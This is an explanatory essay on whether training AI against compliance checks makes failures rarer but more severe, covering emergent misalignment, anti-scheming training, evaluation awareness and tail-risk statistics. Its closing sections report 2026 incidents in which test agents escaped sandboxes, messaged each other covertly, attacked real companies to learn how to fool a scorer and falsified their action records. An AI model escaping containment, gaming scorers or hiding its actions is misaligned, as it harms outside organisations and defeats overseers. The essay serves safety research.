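| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can be innocuous. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

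If 1 request in 1,000 contains a cue, and the model misbehaves on 22.3% of those requests and no others, it will misbehave about twice in 10,000 requests. A test on 1,000 typical requests would have an 80% chance of finding no misbehaviour. Without the helpful conversation in its training data, the model would also misbehave on ordinary questions, and a tester would quickly notice. Mixing in that conversation made the failure rare, but the model still misbehaves as broadly as before when the cue is present.

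Training GPT-4o on helpful examples after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 of these examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The coding instruction made misaligned answers ten times as common, but they were still only 0.41% of the total. Dubiński and colleagues say the remedies they tested often make misbehaviour less common even when a cue is present, so the failures have not simply moved elsewhere.

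In one experiment, a failure became rarer in ordinary use but more likely under a cue. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a particular format. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when the researchers reused that prompt in testing, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also made the claim when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

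The failure became more frequent under one prompt, but not more harmful. Across the open-ended questions, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time with that prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation.

These experiments were small and used supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and its model also wrote out its reasoning. Both differences may help. Under the original inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the misalignment.

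### Covert actions and the recognition of tests

Safety training can also target deception itself. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen and colleagues. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that developers did not intend. As a stand-in for it, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

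"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall and reason about written principles against covert action before acting. It then tested them in more than 180 situations, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some serious cases remained.

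If serious failures are harder to train away, as severe fires are harder to put out, they will make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if there are fewer of them. To find out whether training made serious failures more common, researchers would need to count them separately before and after training.

The models also often recognised that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness reduced covert actions, and they could not rule out that it partly caused the improvement. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by adding thoughts about evaluation to a model's reasoning or removing them.

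Suppose a trained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests and acts covertly in 0.4% of all tests, it acts covertly in 4% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Recognition alone could explain all of o3's improvement only if training had raised the share of tests it recognised from zero to about 97%. Part of the improvement is therefore probably real, but o3 may act covertly more than 0.4% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it.

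It is hard to measure how often a model recognises a test, because the model may not mention it. The UK AI Security Institute asked two of Anthropic's models after each interaction whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 remarked unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who searched only for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

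Abdelnabi and Salem found that changing a model's awareness of tests shifted its behaviour by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model, so recognising a test does not always make a model safer. Researchers have also found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving while its reasoning looks harmless.

### Experiments in which common and rare failures both fell

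Few experiments measure typical and worst-case failures in the same model before and after training. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, did so with a game where a language model must keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password. About 1 in 300 was a much stronger attack, which the researchers had optimised against the original model.

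Researchers trained a model so that testers could forecast its worst failures more accurately from a small sample. In a version of the training that changed the model as little as possible, the chance of a leak on a typical prompt fell by a factor of about 1.6 million, while the highest chance on any prompt fell by a factor of about 400. A tester who assumed that both had fallen by the same factor would have underestimated the highest chance by a factor of about 4,000. The researchers' main method, however, reduced the highest chance more than the typical one.

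The training had penalised a leak only in the first word of a reply, so a model could have passed by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum also checked for this in 8,064 longer replies. An untrained model leaked the password 388 times, including 170 times only after the first word, while the trained model never leaked it.

An early version without safeguards had the opposite effect on the worst case. Forecasts became much more accurate, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training rewarded only accurate forecasts, and a model can become more predictable by becoming riskier. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking changes that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. In the early version, the check on predictability made the worst failure more likely, but it did not make a leak any more harmful.

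A second experiment used a measure closer to severity, called regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with taking the best possible route. The agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Training raised the average reward on ordinary layouts by 27% and cut the worst regret on new layouts to less than a third of its earlier level. Training only to maximise reward also improved both, but by less. These tasks are small and artificial, but they show that typical performance can improve without making the worst case worse.

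Evidence from agents on more realistic tasks is encouraging but less direct. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models on simulated tasks such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Safety training improved their safety scores on new tasks, and on average 84% of the gain remained after later training for helpfulness. Plaut used one AI judge to select the training examples and another to score the results, so the models had not just learned to score well with a single judge.

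But the safety scale ran from 0 to 3, and a likely mild harm and a possible severe one both scored 1. A model could therefore have replaced the first with the second without changing its score. Plaut's results show that average safety improved, but they cannot rule out such a change in individual tasks.

Removing one failure can also strengthen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied training that rewards consistent behaviour without needing human labels. In models that researchers had deliberately given various faults, this training suppressed reward hacking and the broad misalignment that follows narrow training, but it increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It exchanged some kinds of failure for another, although sycophancy is neither rare nor catastrophic in most conversations.

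None of these experiments found that failures became more severe as they became rarer. Most could not have, because they recorded how often a model failed or its average score, not how much harm each failure caused.

### A direct test

A direct test would compare the whole distribution of harm before and after training. Suppose each of a model's small failures causes 1 unit of harm and each severe failure causes 1,000, and that training against a check cuts the small failures by 90%. The table shows three possible outcomes for the severe failures.

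| Per million tasks | Before training | Severe failures also fall | Severe failures unchanged | Severe failures increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small failures | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe failures | 10 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Total harm | 20,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 51,000 |
| Chance that a test of 10,000 tasks includes a severe failure | 10% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

In all three cases, an ordinary test would find about 10 small failures instead of 100 and would probably find no severe ones. Even in the last case, where total harm has more than doubled, it would miss the severe failures about six times in ten.

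The researchers would need a comparison copy that received the same amount of training without the check, since extra training might change the model anyway. They would also need several copies of each kind. In the Hitler experiment, some models gave the false identity in none of their answers to one test prompt and others gave it in 90%, although the researchers had trained them all in the same way.

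Researchers would have to define severity before they saw the results, and read the agent's work on each task from start to finish. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit that found 65 unsafe actions by AI agents. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A simple text search missed 77% of them, and a task that counts as a success can still include such an action.

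Test tasks should differ from those in training. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained simulated quadcopters and AI office agents to imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one. Both behaviours were about equally easy to learn on the training tasks, but safe behaviour carried over to new tasks considerably less well. Some test tasks should also contain cues from the training data, and some should be realistic enough that the model does not recognise them as tests.

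The tasks would also have to resemble actual use and be the same before and after training. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely 12 models were to consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that the likelihood varied substantially with both the mix of prompts and the model.

The main obstacle is the number of tasks required. If training doubled the severe failures in the table from 10 to 20 per million tasks, researchers would need to run each copy on about 2.4 million tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They would also need to repeat each request, because a model's answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one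 once, choosing the most likely word at every step, but it complied at least once with 74.0% of them when it gave 10,000 varied answers to each.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful ones. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of an answer. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They did not compare models before and after safety training, but researchers could use the method to do so.

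The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack. It estimates how likely a harmful answer is, but someone must still judge how much damage that answer would do. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that when agents can act on real systems, deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

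## How much a clean record can prove

Comparing severe failures directly would take millions of tasks. Before releasing a system, a developer usually has far fewer results, and sometimes none of them is a failure. How much a clean record proves depends partly on its length and partly on how the developer obtained it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. Its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record would be surprising if p were large, so statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

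(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a disastrous complication of an operation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in trials.

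An AI agent that completes 10,000 tasks without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it could fail 300 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the developer cannot tell that from the record. To rule out an average of more than one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million tasks without a failure. A single failure in the 10,000 tasks would raise that upper limit only to about 4.7 in 10,000, so a clean record is not much stronger evidence than a nearly clean one.

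### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than that. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite civil airliners, for which the most frequently quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

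They calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. If a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for T hours without failing, its chance of running for another t hours is

T/(T + t)

A period of testing without failure justifies even odds that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing, so 1,000 clean hours justify even odds on 1,000 more. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing, which would take a single computer about 114,000 years.

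Other kinds of evidence help less than one might expect. If a development method has produced ten programs, all reliable enough, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the expected chance that the next program will be reliable enough is 11/12, about 92%. An observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only 1,000, must essentially have believed in those odds before the test.

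Repairing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testing therefore removes the common faults and leaves rare ones, which may be just as severe. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours before the repair are weaker evidence of reliability. Retraining an AI model likewise weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

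Requirements have become stricter since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. They argue that no fixed number marks the limit of what testing can prove. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the conclusions then depend more on whether the software that runs the tests and judges the results can be trusted. AI developers who test agents on millions of simulated tasks have the same problem.

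### How optimisation breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that nobody used the tested tasks to improve the system. Suppose a program has 10,000 separate faults, each of which causes a failure in one task in a million, so the program fails in 1% of tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks finds about 100 failures, and the developer repairs the 100 faults behind them. If the developer reruns the same tasks, all of them will succeed, and the rule of three would give a limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. But 9,900 faults remain, so the program will fail in 0.99% of new tasks, 33 times that limit.

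If a single common fault had caused all 100 failures, the repair would have solved the problem completely. Repeating the old tasks cannot distinguish between these two cases, but running 10,000 new ones can.

A developer may also test many versions of a system and release the one with the best record. If 20 versions each fail on average in 3 tasks out of 10,000, any one of them has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so.

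The test must also resemble actual use. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of requests from attackers and on no others. If each test task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming from an attacker, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of being clean. If attackers send 1 in 100 tasks after release, the agent will fail once in 1,000 tasks, more than three times the limit inferred from the test. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Prediction is harder still for AI models, because some recognise tests and may behave better in them than in ordinary use.

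Finally, the rule assumes that the check detects every failure. If it detects only a share d of them, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(n × d). When d is 10%, the upper limit after 10,000 tasks with no recorded failure is 30 failures per 10,000 tasks.

Optimisation lowers d, the share of failures that the check detects. Suppose the check originally detects 90% of a model's failures, and training removes exactly those. The check misses all the failures that remain, so d is now zero and a clean record sets no upper limit on the failure rate. A developer who measured d only before training would still believe it was 90%.

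### When a dangerous system is likely to pass

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous, and the 900 safe ones always pass the test. The table shows how many of the systems that pass are dangerous.

| Chance that a dangerous system passes | Dangerous systems among those that pass | Share |
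|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 of 901 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 90 of 990 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

In the top row, a clean record makes danger about 90 times less likely than it was before the test, while in the bottom row it leaves the likelihood unchanged. The record alone doesn't show which row applies. The bottom row applies if developers train every system until it passes.

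A clean record can even be a bad sign. If 10% of systems are dangerous, and 99% of those pass a test but only 80% of safe systems do, perhaps because the safe ones make harmless mistakes, then 12% of the systems that pass are dangerous. For the same reason, investors who dropped every fund with a losing year ended up mostly with funds that sold crash insurance.

Developers could deliberately train some models to be dangerous and see how many pass the compliance check. But these models might be easier to catch than ones that became dangerous by accident.

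The starting probability also matters, especially when there are no failures to learn from. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 10,000 clean tasks, for example, one common choice of starting probability gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, and another gives about 1 in 20,000.

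It also warns that using an upper limit to be cautious can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a developer can repair only one of two tools. The old tool has failed 100 times in 10,000 uses, a rate of 1%. The new one has not failed in 100 uses, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3%. A developer who treated that limit as an estimate would repair the new tool, even if its design gave good reason to think it was safer.

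### Forecasting failures from near misses

Test results can show how close a system came to failing even when it never failed. A language model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate the probability p that each prompt will produce a harmful answer. They convert it into a score,

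−ln(−ln p)

which is higher for riskier prompts. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to how rarely a prompt scores that high. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among many more prompts.

On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In the following example that factor is 2, so each row has half as many zeros as the one before.

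| Number of prompts | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each on this model would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But the line predicts that 100,000 prompts would include one that produces a harmful answer about once in ten attempts.

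Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts missed by much more than that. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

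Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. The method can also fail if a rare, dangerous kind of prompt appears in use but happened to be missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real users' prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

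Making a model safer does not necessarily make the forecast more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that lowering every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. For example, if the forecast for the highest score is 20 and the true highest is 40, halving every score changes these to 10 and 20. The highest score is now lower, but the forecast is still half the true value.

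In the two main experiments, training only to minimise risk made the worst cases safer. In the password game, it reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, about as much as training for accurate forecasts did. The forecast training also cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in the grid with traps and about 60 in the password game, so the typical error shrank by factors of about 4 and 8. Minimising risk alone cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6 in the password game but 15 in the grid, so the forecast training was not always necessary.

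A forecast that developers train against becomes another compliance check. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training, as they did when they looked for leaks later in a reply. In a harder version of the password game, they tried five other forecasting methods, whose squared errors fell by factors of 153 to 632. These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

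### Searching for dangerous cases

Testers can also look for rare failures by oversampling dangerous inputs and correcting for this afterwards. This is importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues also used, except that they altered the model instead of its inputs. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a tester writes a test of 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them dangerous. If 50 of the dangerous requests cause a failure, the failure rate in the test is 1 in 200. Dangerous requests are 100,000 times as common in the test as in actual use, so the estimated failure rate in use is 1 in 20 million.

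*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on three small language models. It estimated the chance of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, allowing each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Oversampling was the most accurate, followed by extrapolating from the model's internal activity, then ordinary sampling.

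But oversampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no such inputs and the estimate is exactly zero. Taking that zero literally would be the same mistake as treating a clean record as proof of safety. An extrapolation method from Wu and Hilton's study avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the better method depends on whether missed dangers or false alarms do more harm.

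Developers can train a model on the dangerous inputs they find, which makes those failures less likely. However, Wu and Hilton note that protection against inputs found by one search method generally carries over poorly to inputs found by another, so developers should test the retrained model with a different search method.

Forecasting from ordinary prompts doesn't require a search, but it can miss a kind of danger those prompts don't include. Oversampling can find that danger if the tester knows where to look. Using both methods partly offsets the weaknesses of each.

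### What to report beside a failure count

A count of zero failures means little without details of the test. The table shows what a developer might report for an AI agent that completed 10,000 tasks without a failure.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failures | None in 10,000 tasks |
| Near misses | 12 attempts to delete files outside the agent's own folder, all blocked |
| Severity | The worst failure possible in use would destroy a customer's database |
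| Coverage | 400 tasks in which the agent had permission to delete data; none with a hostile user |
| Cases held back from training | 2,000 tasks that nobody used to train the agent or choose between versions |

The failure count leaves out the 12 blocked deletions, but they are a warning, as the burnt seals were on shuttles that returned safely. A low number of near misses is reassuring only if the developer hasn't penalised the agent or its users for producing them.

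The more harm each failure can cause, the more tasks a test needs. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that evidence should be stricter when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. If each failure causes 1,000 units of harm, as for System B in the earlier comparison, then 10,000 clean tasks are still consistent with an expected loss of 0.3 per task. That is 30 times the loss from System A, which fails often but does little harm each time. Showing that the expected loss is no higher than System A's would take 300,000 clean tasks, or 30 million if each failure caused 100,000 units of harm.

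The upper limit also depends on which tasks are counted. For the 400 tasks in which the agent could delete data, it is 3 in 400, or 0.75%, which is 25 times the limit for the whole test. The test provides no limit for hostile users, because it did not include any. When a study reports no cases of harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. For an agent, that could mean asking whether anyone checked its work after the task ended, since a deleted backup may go unnoticed for months. Navaie writes that people can use capable AI systems in effectively unlimited ways, so no finite set of tests can cover them all.

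If the developer used the other 8,000 tasks for training, only the 2,000 held-back tasks count as independent evidence. A clean record on those gives a limit of 15 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. Once the developer uses the held-back tasks to find and fix failures, those tasks become training cases too, and the next test needs new ones.

Outside checks would help, but they seem to be uncommon. In a small pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or attack test of its central claim. Four reported worst-case results or results under attack. Navaie assessed the papers alone, and the sample is so small that up to 28% of all such papers could still cite an independent check.

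## AI incidents of 2026 and the records before them

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each found that AI agents they were testing had acted against real organisations. If optimising for a compliance check makes failures rarer but more severe, such incidents should follow a clean record. An earlier self-driving car accident shows more directly how a measure against small failures can weaken the response to a severe one.

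### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her movement history, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour.

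The car then waited for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard or the operator was meant to take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could only soften a collision, not prevent it. So when the second was up, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

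This is an example of the trade route. Uber accepted a slower response to real emergencies, which are rare, to have fewer false alarms, which are frequent and obvious. The NTSB thought a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development, but found that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

The delay alone may have made little difference to this crash, because the software also limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake. By a rough calculation, braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 34 miles per hour. If the car could have applied the maximum permitted force immediately, the speed would have dropped to about 17 miles per hour.

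The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the rest. Uber switched the system off whenever its own software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands, not because of false alarms.

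Relaxation contributed too. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had hurt anyone, by the rule of three the rate of serious crashes could still have been as high as one in about 17,000 trips.

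Uber's earlier crash record gave little hint of this danger. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car hit something in only two (a bent post and a parked car). After the fatal crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. The delay may therefore have had no benefit, at least at low speeds.

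### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models exploit security flaws. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model broke out of the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers, obtained passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which agents given impossible tasks worked for a very long time and influenced one another through messages.

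But the same report describes two months of warnings. On 8 May an agent in training could not reach the files it needed, so it tried to reach the internet by breaking through a shared software service. It failed, but within days other agents were using the service to leave each other messages. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

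On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The test continued until the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages and reached the internet again.

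OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Either way, the record before the attack already contained a series of smaller failures, as Heinrich's accident triangle would suggest.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI says it paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. This incident fits the claim better, because ordinary use revealed failures that the formal tests had missed. But limited use within the company was enough to reveal them, and OpenAI wrote new tests before restoring some access.

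The decision of 27 June to let the test continue resembles normalisation of deviance, but NASA's managers had known about their damaged seals for years. The OpenAI leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages when testing resumed. The company had also repaired the weaknesses it knew about, so it had not simply decided that such break-ins were acceptable.

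### What training had rewarded

The more direct test of the claim is whether training made small failures rarer and severe ones more likely. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. This could leave the hacks that are hardest to notice, much as firefighting can remove mostly mild fires. But when OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on.

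One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original exactly, and it was rewarded for the result in training. Other agents earned rewards after probing parts of the system they were not supposed to use, and this behaviour became more common during one of the runs.

OpenAI's data on messages between agents come closer to the pattern. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. For example, if agents consistently sent 100 unauthorised messages per million tasks, the number of serious ones could rise from 1 to 20 without changing the total.

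Even so, minor failures did not decrease in that run, and OpenAI does not describe any check on these messages that training could have taught the agents to pass. OpenAI discovered the trend only afterwards, and believes the behaviour began because it had trained models to cooperate through an approved messaging tool, and they kept trying to cooperate where no such tool was available.

Pressure to pass a check contributed to the attack itself. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and an agent that keeps trying to pass an impossible task can succeed only by cheating. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

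Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

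The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions for signs of cheating. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify that record, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications. This suggests that adding such a check could lead agents to hide their cheating instead of giving it up.

The investigation could not establish how far training had caused any of this. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They spent six days at the company, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their remit. Most of the evidence about training therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

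### Six breaches in 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest breaches dated from April. Anthropic had not noticed them, and neither had Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it, or the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

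For about three months, Anthropic's record appeared to show no failures of this kind. The record was wrong because nobody had examined the runs closely enough, and Anthropic's account gives no sign that the models had learned to hide what they did. The effect was still the same as if they had, because anyone reading the record would have seen no reason to stop the tests.

The models had to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models mostly assumed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, they got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems.

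Six breaches in 141,006 runs is one in about 23,500. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 96% chance of finding none. But the rate is an average over many different tests, and the models may have been far more likely to attack a real system in the tests that brought them into contact with one. Four of the six breaches occurred in repeated runs of the same test and affected the same organisation.

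The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. If the pattern holds, newer models are becoming less likely to cause this kind of severe failure.

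### Ten runs in 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected unusual data transfers from its own research systems on 28 July, during a routine cybersecurity test. It had run the test 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

According to Information Security Buzz, AISI was testing seven models and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. The agents tried to deceive software maintainers and to insert malicious code into a public project. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says these attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

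The failure occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, so it was not rare. At that rate, 20 runs under the same conditions would have had an 82% chance of including at least one failure. If earlier tests had used those conditions, someone checking the results would probably have seen the behaviour. Earlier tests probably missed it because they did not combine a live connection, reduced safeguards and a task of this kind.

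The 8% combines results from different models, so it isn't an estimate for any one of them. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some of the others. Neither model is commercially available in the form AISI tested. AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

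### Access, ability and the number of tests

Other changes could explain these incidents without any exchange of small failures for large ones. The table compares the three cases.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents broke out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
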